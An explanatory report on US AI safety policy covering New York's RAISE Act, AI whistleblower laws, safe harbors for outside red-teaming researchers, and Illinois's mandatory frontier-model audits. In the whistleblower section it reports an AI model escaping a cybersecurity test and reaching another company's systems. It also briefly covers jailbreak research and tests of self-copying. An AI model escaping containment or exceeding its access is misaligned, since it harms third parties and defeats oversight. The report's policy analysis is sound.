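New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the bill, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

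Its public campaign relied on the same kind of allies. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, worked with the family group ParentsTogether to organize a letter from more than 150 parents. It also signed a coalition letter in November that reused part of the SB 53 letter, changing "our children" to "our young people". The R Street Institute complained of "unworkable burdens on technology developers" in *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, made Bores its first named target.

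On December 15, in the statement "Not Water It Down" (2025), Tech Oversight Project director Sacha Haworth urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Hochul signed it four days later, but lawmakers had reportedly agreed to approve her changes the following January, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. A New York State Senate amendment then replaced the whole text with one that closely follows SB 53, in places word for word.

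Haworth still called the signing a victory over Big Tech. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) was also pleased because companies would face similar rules in both states. Opposing groups can more easily welcome the same law when its penalties are small, and New York Law Journal (2025) described the stakes as "modest".

The final RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). New York kept that phrase, which is much like the one California dropped. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it at least every two years and pay a required share (Public.Law,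 *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services opened registration in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law that same month.

Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a rule would test the coalition in a way that disclosure hasn't, because its members would have to decide when a company should be required to shut down a model.

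### What disclosure leaves out

Newsom's experts wrote that transparency "is not sufficient without a broader ecosystem to complement it", because developers can only disclose what they know. They argued that outside evaluators would find more, partly because developers often have little in common with the people AI harms most. This argument was the part of their report most likely to appeal to a civil rights group. The closest provision in SB 53 was for audits, but these would only have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans, and legislators removed them from the bill.

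A more basic objection is that the disclosures SB 53 requires from developers would not help a job applicant rejected by hiring software. She would want to know that software was involved, what information it used and how to challenge the result. The disclosures would tell her none of this, because unfair rejections don't count as a catastrophic risk, however many there are, and the software may not use a frontier model at all. The employer has the information she needs, but SB 53 places no duties on employers.

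Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as passed, did address her problem. It required businesses to tell people when AI played a substantial part in an important decision about them, and to explain decisions that went against them. People could also correct wrong information and appeal. But a rule like this affects employers, landlords, banks and insurers, not just a handful of AI companies, so it has many more potential opponents. Colorado's legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

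California's AB 2930, a 2024 bill, would have made companies show that their automated decision systems didn't discriminate. Consumer Watchdog reported that legislators limited it to employment, leaving out housing, health care and financial services, and took enforcement away from the attorney general. It never became law.

The dispute over AB 2930 also involved different people, and AI safety groups had no obvious part in it. The bill seems to have started with input from companies such as Workday, which sells hiring software, and privacy advocates criticized it, according to Consumer Watchdog. California's privacy agency withheld its support because it wanted power to enforce the bill and stronger language on risk assessments.

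A group can support both kinds of disclosure, and SB 53 doesn't stop California from regulating hiring software. Some legislators have worked on both. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2930 and chaired the committee that asked for audits in SB 53. Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act* (2025), a bill against algorithmic discrimination, five months before the RAISE Act passed. But advocates with limited staff may have to do less on a hiring bill if they help with a frontier bill, and a frontier law does little for them if discrimination is their main concern.

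## Joint work on whistleblower protection

Transparency laws like SB 53 rely on companies to report honestly, and often only their employees can tell when they don't. Whistleblower laws protect those employees from retaliation. As with disclosure rules, AI harms groups and AI safety groups can support whistleblower laws together without agreeing on which harm matters most.

### The legal gap

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private employees generally have protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. California's general law, for example, applies when an employee has reasonable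 cause to believe that someone has broken a law.

An AI researcher may see a serious danger but have no violation to report. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government agency.

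Confidentiality agreements further weaken whistleblower protection. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he wouldn't agree never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

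In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. LawAI, a legal research institute, credits the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork with persuading some lawmakers that new legislation was needed.

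### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 addressed part of the Right to Warn signers' complaint by letting some employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53 itself or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk.

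The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or advocacy groups. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must tell them every month what the company has done about the report.

Wiener's September 2025 amendments removed contractors from these protections. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell criticizes the late changes for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is a little harsh, since the law does create a new right, but few people have it. For example, an engineer who doesn't work on safety but happens to discover a dangerous capability isn't covered.

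SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk limits these protections too. An employee who thinks a chatbot is endangering individual teenagers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law and show that she reasonably believed the company was breaking some other rule.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk, the bill's original cosponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House version.

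The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is much broader than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it isn't limited to companies that build frontier models. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
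- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

They could take these reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then sue in federal court if the department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. The employee could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights.

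The bill could therefore protect a researcher who reports that a company is ignoring a model's ability to help make a bioweapon. Unlike SB 53, it could also protect an engineer who reports that hiring software breaks federal discrimination law.

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee had to consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's office listed the signers in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Three were from the AI safety side: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and Secure AI Project. The others included the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge, Demand Progress and several whistleblower organizations. In one sentence, the signers mentioned both powerful models released without proper safeguards and leaked data on "youth digital harms".

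The federal bill's supporters included CDT, a prominent digital rights organization that is not among the registered supporters of California's SB 53. The ACLU, EPIC and the Leadership Conference were still absent, as were the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Supporters did not have to give up much to back the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn* that he saw no "huge giveaway to industry" in it, and that the most one could say against it was that it didn't go far enough. Whistleblower protection also appeals to both parties. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that people have sometimes seen whistleblower laws as pro-labor measures associated with Democrats, but that conservatives have become more suspicious of large technology companies.

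None of these efforts produced a vote. The bill was referred to Cassidy's committee in May 2025 and had not moved by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, and in August they were still urging Congress to act. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections.

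Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee had no right to complain. They also want the bill to forbid agreements that discourage reporting. As written, it prevents a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who has already made a protected report, which may not reassure an employee who is still deciding whether to report.

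Financial law offers a model for protecting AI whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize a company for imposing an agreement that impedes whistleblowers, even if the agreement never silences anyone. In fiscal year 2024 the commission brought a record number of such cases, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

### The letter of December 2025

On December 2, 2025, the National Whistleblower Center and nine other organizations wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any federal measure that would override state AI laws. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* connects harms that the two camps usually discuss separately. It describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The signers also warn about chemical and biological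 weapons, loss of control and "power grabs". They argue that in each case an employee may be the first to learn of the danger and have good reason to keep quiet.

They claim that preemption would hollow out whistleblower rights in three steps:

1. It would eliminate state standards, such as rules on AI in hiring and housing, that define what employees can report.
2. It would leave employees with a right to report violations of laws that no longer exist. Many states protect reports of legal violations, and courts in 47 states protect some employees who report breaches of state public policy, but those protections need a law or policy to refer to.
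3. It would eliminate SB 53's protection for people who report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law.

Federal civil rights and consumer laws would remain after preemption, as would general state laws unless Congress overrode those too, so the claim about standards is overstated. The effect also depends on how Congress preempts state law. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without repealing them, so an employee might still have been able to report a violation. It is unclear how a court would treat a report about an unenforceable law.

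The argument about empty rights is stronger, at least for laws specific to AI. An employee could still report fraud, but the right to report violations of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would be of little use if that law had no force. Employees would also lose SB 53's danger clause if Congress preempted the whole law and passed nothing in its place, though Congress could choose to exempt employment protections.

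The signers support the federal whistleblower bill but insist Congress must never trade it for preemption of state law. The table compares California's current protections with those that would remain after such a trade. Some entries are uncertain because no court has interpreted the bill.

| What an employee reports | California law now | Federal bill, with state AI laws preempted |
|---|---|---|
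| A company ignores signs that its model could help make a bioweapon | Protected if the employee's job is to manage such risks | Protected |
| A developer breaks its own published safety framework | Protected | Protected only if this creates a substantial danger or breaks federal law |
| A chatbot endangers individual teenagers | Protected only if the employee reasonably believes the company is breaking a law | Probably protected |
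| An employer breaks a state rule on AI in hiring | Protected | Not protected unless the employer also breaks federal law |

Gitau and colleagues explain that the second and fourth results occur because the bill protects reports of federal violations but not state ones. They want Congress to extend the protection to reports of violations of state AI laws. Without that change, harms-focused groups would lose more from the trade, at least on whistleblowing. Safety-focused groups would keep protection for the reports they care about most, and it would cover more people than SB 53 does.

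The signers have another argument that applies to both camps: whistleblowers take risks because they expect somebody to act. A researcher might be free to tell Congress about a dangerous model, but if Congress had overridden SB 53 without setting its own standards, California's attorney general would have no frontier AI law to enforce.

Raine's case supports their argument less than they suggest. They write that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting the warning signs externally, and that state laws aim to fill this gap. The first claim is too strong, because California's general law might have protected an employee who reasonably suspected a legal violation. SB 53 would not have filled the gap, because it applies only to much larger disasters. The federal bill probably would have, so his death is a better argument for passing that bill than for keeping SB 53.

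Most of the organizations that signed specialize in whistleblowing or corruption, such as the Government Accountability Project and Transparency International U.S. The seven individual signers included Kokotajlo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. None of the main harms-focused or safety-focused organizations signed, not even the four that had backed the federal bill in June (CDT, ARI, Encode and Secure AI Project).

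Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement. CDT had already signed the Leadership Conference's letter against the moratorium, and Gitau and colleagues link to a copy of the December letter hosted on ARI's website. The whistleblower groups may have written the December letter for their own network.

The two whistleblower letters count slightly against the prediction that opposing a measure attracts broader support than promoting one. The June letter supporting a bill had 22 signers from both camps, while the December letter opposing preemption had ten organizations, nearly all from one specialty. But the Leadership Conference's letter against the moratorium had more than 50 signers, so the convener may matter as much as the cause.

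### What insiders changed in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action, including a kill switch, a pause on advanced AI and a special House committee. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The proposals Solender described did not include the whistleblower bill.

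Coxon's warning was mainly about the future, but other insiders complained about how companies were already behaving. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that outsiders can almost never establish whether such a firing is retaliation.

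By October, OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. They said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company.

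The firings gave progressives a labor grievance as well as a warning about AI. *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), in the left-wing news outlet Common Dreams, quoted a campaigner who accused OpenAI of firing "the very people hired to keep us safe". On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives had reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

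In 2023, many harms-side critics thought safety researchers were too close to AI companies. It is harder to suspect this of people whom a company has fired or who gave up their shares to criticize it. But so far, the new support is easier to find among progressive politicians and campaigners than among the civil rights organizations that did not sign the earlier letters. The New York City Council has been a venue for both camps. Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon to testify on October 5 as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A witness from the AI Now Institute testified before a council committee the same month.

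The proposed federal bill protects reports to managers, government agencies and Congress, so it would have helped only some of these insiders. The employees who warned OpenAI's executives might have qualified, but the bill would not have covered Coxon's statements to the public. For the same reason, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee for sharing safety concerns with a researcher at an outside organization like Redwood.

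## Independent audits and legal protection for outside researchers

Auditors and outside researchers can find problems that a company's staff missed or never looked for, whereas whistleblowers can only reveal what somebody inside already knows. Both camps want more outside scrutiny, and they complain about its absence in almost the same words. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI's effects on society, and about a dozen other civil society groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." FLI wrote much the same about SB 1047. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project complains that AI companies "grade their own homework". However, the complaints differ in what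 the companies are assessing themselves on.

### Four kinds of scrutiny

People use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely for at least four activities.

| Activity | What it examines | Who picks the examiner | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Whether a system in use treats groups of people differently | Usually the company that sells or uses the system | Harms side |
| Compliance audit | Whether a developer follows its own safety policy | The developer | Safety side |
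| Pre-release testing | What a new model can do and whether its safeguards hold | The developer, by invitation | Mostly the safety side |
| Uninvited research | Any flaw in a product that people can already use | Nobody | Computer security and the harms side |

Harms-side researchers have the longest record with bias audits. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Its error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies that sold the software hadn't asked for the audit.

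A company needs a safety policy before anyone can audit its compliance. Starting in 2023, safety organizations such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, encouraged developers to write these policies. Before GPT-4 was released, METR's founders tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources.

Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the others. A developer could follow its safety policy while employers use its model to reject applicants unfairly, and a hiring tool could pass a bias audit even though the model behind it would help somebody make a weapon.

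Protecting uninvited research requires less agreement within a coalition than writing an audit law does, because researchers choose what to look for. The groups only have to agree that companies shouldn't punish people for looking.

### How company rules deter outsiders

Longpre and his 22 co-authors work on AI testing, privacy, security and law. On March 5, 2024, they published their paper with an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans.

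To learn whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to, just as a criminal would. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney prohibited many such tests in their terms of service, including jailbreaking (using prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A company that caught a researcher breaking these rules could close the researcher's account without giving a reason, which would also cut off access the researcher needed for other work.

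Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, an artist working with the scientist Gary Marcus found what the pair called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refunds, and such suspensions can soon cost a user hundreds of dollars. In its terms of service, Midjourney warned anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

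Some researchers also avoid trouble by studying milder problems than they would like, or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. Many test Meta's Llama models because nobody can cut off a copy that runs on the researcher's own computer. Some companies invite outside researchers in, but those with friends at the company seem more likely to get access. In a talk hosted by FAR.AI, also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

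The evidence for these effects comes mostly from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom did the research anyway. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They show that companies have banned good-faith researchers, but can't show how often this happens or how much research never took place.

The paper's comparison of seven companies' written policies is firmer evidence. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a way to appeal them. Several companies already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, such as ways to break into accounts, but those promises didn't cover someone who showed that a model produced hate speech.

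### What a safe harbor would change

The proposal has a legal half and a technical half. Under the legal half, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed rules, such as protecting privacy and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Without that promise, a company might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorized access to computers, or under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. OpenAI had already argued in court that *The New York Times* hacked ChatGPT while gathering evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

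A company can't waive criminal law, however. In some places it is illegal to make a model produce certain images, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to publish guidance and perhaps pass laws to protect this kind of testing. The limit matters to child-safety groups because researchers are least free to test for the images those groups most want to prevent.

The technical half deals with account bans. Longpre and colleagues offer companies two ways to do it:

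- Universities, nonprofits or a government program could decide which researchers get protected access. Each organization would have its own access keys and would answer for any misuse of them.
- Companies could keep control of access but commit to a transparent appeals process, with published criteria, a deadline and a reason for each decision. Independent reviewers would ideally take part.

Someone also has to decide which researchers are acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, which weakened their promises, because a company embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company not have sole discretion. They would judge researchers by their conduct rather than their identity, and a court would decide afterward if necessary.

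One objection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a criminal would break the law or the disclosure rules and so lose the protection. That is a good answer for legal protection, because a company could still sue. It is weaker for protection against account suspension, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open gives up a way to stop misuse while it is happening. Finding out later does little harm if the researcher is looking for plagiarized film stills, but it is too late if the model has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon. A safety group might therefore want reviewers to approve the riskiest tests in advance, while a harms group might worry that the reviewers would exclude a company's critics.

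### Who signed the letter

More than 350 people eventually signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by some of the letter's organizers. ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* describes the early signers as researchers, academics, creatives, journalists and legal professionals.

When the letter came out, Nitasha Tiku named six of the signers in *The Washington Post*. None of them works mainly on catastrophic risk. Three have spent much of their careers on harms that automated systems already cause. Deborah Raji audits algorithms, the journalist Julia Angwin investigated software that scores criminal defendants, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Renée DiResta, who studies online disinformation, and Marietje Schaake, a former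 member of the European Parliament who writes about the power of technology companies, are also closer to the harms side. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, belongs to neither camp.

A reporter chooses well-known names, so this sample probably understates the safety side's role. Longpre and colleagues thank Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both known for work on AI alignment, for their comments on the paper. FAR.AI, which hosted Longpre's talk, had registered its support for SB 1047. Still, the letter seems to have begun with harms-side and technical researchers, and safety researchers seem to have found it easy to support. Support for SB 53, by contrast, began with safety groups and spread to others.

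### Borrowing from hackers

The safe harbor came from computer security, not from either camp. Security researchers spent decades arguing with companies that threatened to sue them, and developed conventions that most large technology companies now accept. Under these conventions, a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits a reasonable time before publishing it. The company agrees not to retaliate, and sometimes pays a reward called a bug bounty. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers.

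The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to fight bias in AI, asked whether the same arrangement could work for social harms in its 2022 report *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* Twitter had made an early attempt in 2021, when it offered prizes to anyone who could find bias in the software it used to crop photographs. The winner showed that the software favored slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces.

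ARVA, a nonprofit that catalogs flaws in AI systems, credited the Algorithmic Justice League's report when it endorsed the 2024 letter. It drew on the report's idea that voluntary programs could lead to deeper change if they taught organizations how to act on what people reported. Without that ability, a company could accept a researcher's report of biased software and keep using the software.

The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, proposed that the rules on retaliation and on how quickly flaws must be fixed should eventually cover reports of AI misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. People worried about bias and safety advocates worried about misalignment could thus both use conventions that security researchers had already worked out, without accepting each other's account of what was wrong with AI.

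### What came of the letter

Researchers first looked to copyright law for protection. The U.S. Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201 every three years, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for one to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the office turned down an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. An official, Suzy Wilson, stressed that the office was judging only whether Section 1201 applied, not the research itself.

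Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office, thought the harm to researchers came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. A company doesn't need copyright law to close somebody's account. She suggested that legislators or another agency might address the problem. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, had been willing to support an exemption modeled on the one for security research. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full, according to the Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

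The decision was a defeat for the exemption's supporters, but Perlmutter's analysis supports the technical half of the safe harbor proposal. If bans deter more research than lawsuits do, a legal exemption would have helped less than they hoped.

Companies made small changes. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but left the boundaries unclear. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests, but only to researchers it invited. All the leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Nearly a year later the Federation of American Scientists (2024) judged that few had kept the promise. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few offered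 concrete protection for safety research.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposing a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programs that would accept reports on more than security, and a center that would pass each report to everyone it concerned. The center matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Their co-authors included Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's bias contest, Rebecca Portnoff of the child-safety group Thorn, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works mainly on risks from advanced systems. This co-authorship is clearer evidence of collaboration between the AI harms and AI safety camps than the newspaper's six names.

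Legislators have done less, and none of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois protects uninvited researchers from lawsuits or account bans. Illinois will let members of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, but the company could still close the account of the person who found it. Mandatory audits have had more success, perhaps because developers can choose their auditors.

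### Illinois requires audits

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. California legislators had cut an audit requirement from SB 53. New York's legislature had included one in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

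Most of the Illinois law follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including their computing threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* works as follows:

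1. Each year, a large frontier developer hires an auditor who has access to experts on frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking.
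3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

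The NYU center describes the audit as a check on whether developers follow their own frameworks. But the auditor must examine compliance with the whole section of the law, which also requires developers to publish risk assessments and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore catch a company that followed its framework but exaggerated the results.

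The bill passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored it, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, became a co-sponsor. Curran had at first complained that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments then specified who could do an audit and what it should include. The amendments also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028. The emergency management agency, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had asked for changes.

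Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, although both will have to pay for audits. Anthropic argued that the bill would hold every leading developer to practices the best ones already followed. OpenAI wanted similar laws in several large states as a path to a national standard. The opponents included the technology trade groups TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress.

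Secure AI Project was the most visible safety group behind the bill, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, names Wisor among the advocates who helped shape it. The Illinois Senate Democrats' press release, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, also quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, who said the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". The coalition is closer to the harms side, since it campaigns for openness about training data and rules on chatbots. Neither the press release nor Dougherty mentions the ACLU, EPIC or any other national harms-focused group. Illinois lets anyone register a position on a bill by filing a witness slip, so others may have supported it less visibly.

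Harms-side groups had other bills to work on. SB 315 was one of eight in a package on AI, and legislators took up other technology measures in the same weeks. One, which would have stopped landlords from coordinating rents through shared software, passed the Senate 34 to 21. Another, which required AI companies to detect signs that a user might be suicidal, passed 57 to 0. By writing separate bills, legislators avoided the argument over SB 1047, when opponents could complain that one bill on catastrophes neglected everything else. Separate bills also gave the two camps less reason to work together.

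### Whether paid auditors give false comfort

Critics argue that these audits will reassure the public without making anyone safer. NetChoice, whose members include large technology companies, made this argument to an Illinois House committee. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, pointed out that the bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models and nobody licenses the auditors. She predicted that the audits would become "theater" and wanted the state to study whether they were feasible before requiring them.

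In her testimony, she criticized a definition of child safety risk and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, but neither is in the law that passed. Her complaint about standards is accurate, though. The NYU center answers that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop methods. This argument has some merit, since few firms would invest in auditing safety frameworks if nobody had to buy an audit. The Illinois radio station Cities 92.9 reported a more practical reply, that both specialists in AI evaluation and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the work.

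Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies that may not have a single lawyer. Companies of that size are far below the $500 million revenue threshold. Kudon replied that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI. That may be true, but a company with that revenue can afford a lawyer.

Wisor, who supports the law, raised a more serious problem. A company could do everything it promised and pass its audit, but its model might still be dangerous. He wants outside evaluators to judge the risk itself and whether a model is ready for release. The NYU center adds that some promises are too vague to audit, such as a company's statement that it "may" ask outside experts for advice. As with SB 53, a vague framework is easier to obey, but it also lets critics point out how little the company has promised.

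The auditor's dependence on the client is harder to fix. SB 315 prohibits shared ownership and success fees, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Very few companies meet the law's thresholds, so losing one client could severely damage a specialist firm's business.

An experiment in another industry suggests that making auditors more independent can make a large difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Assessing a frontier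 AI company's safety framework is harder than measuring pollution, which probably gives auditors more room to be lenient.

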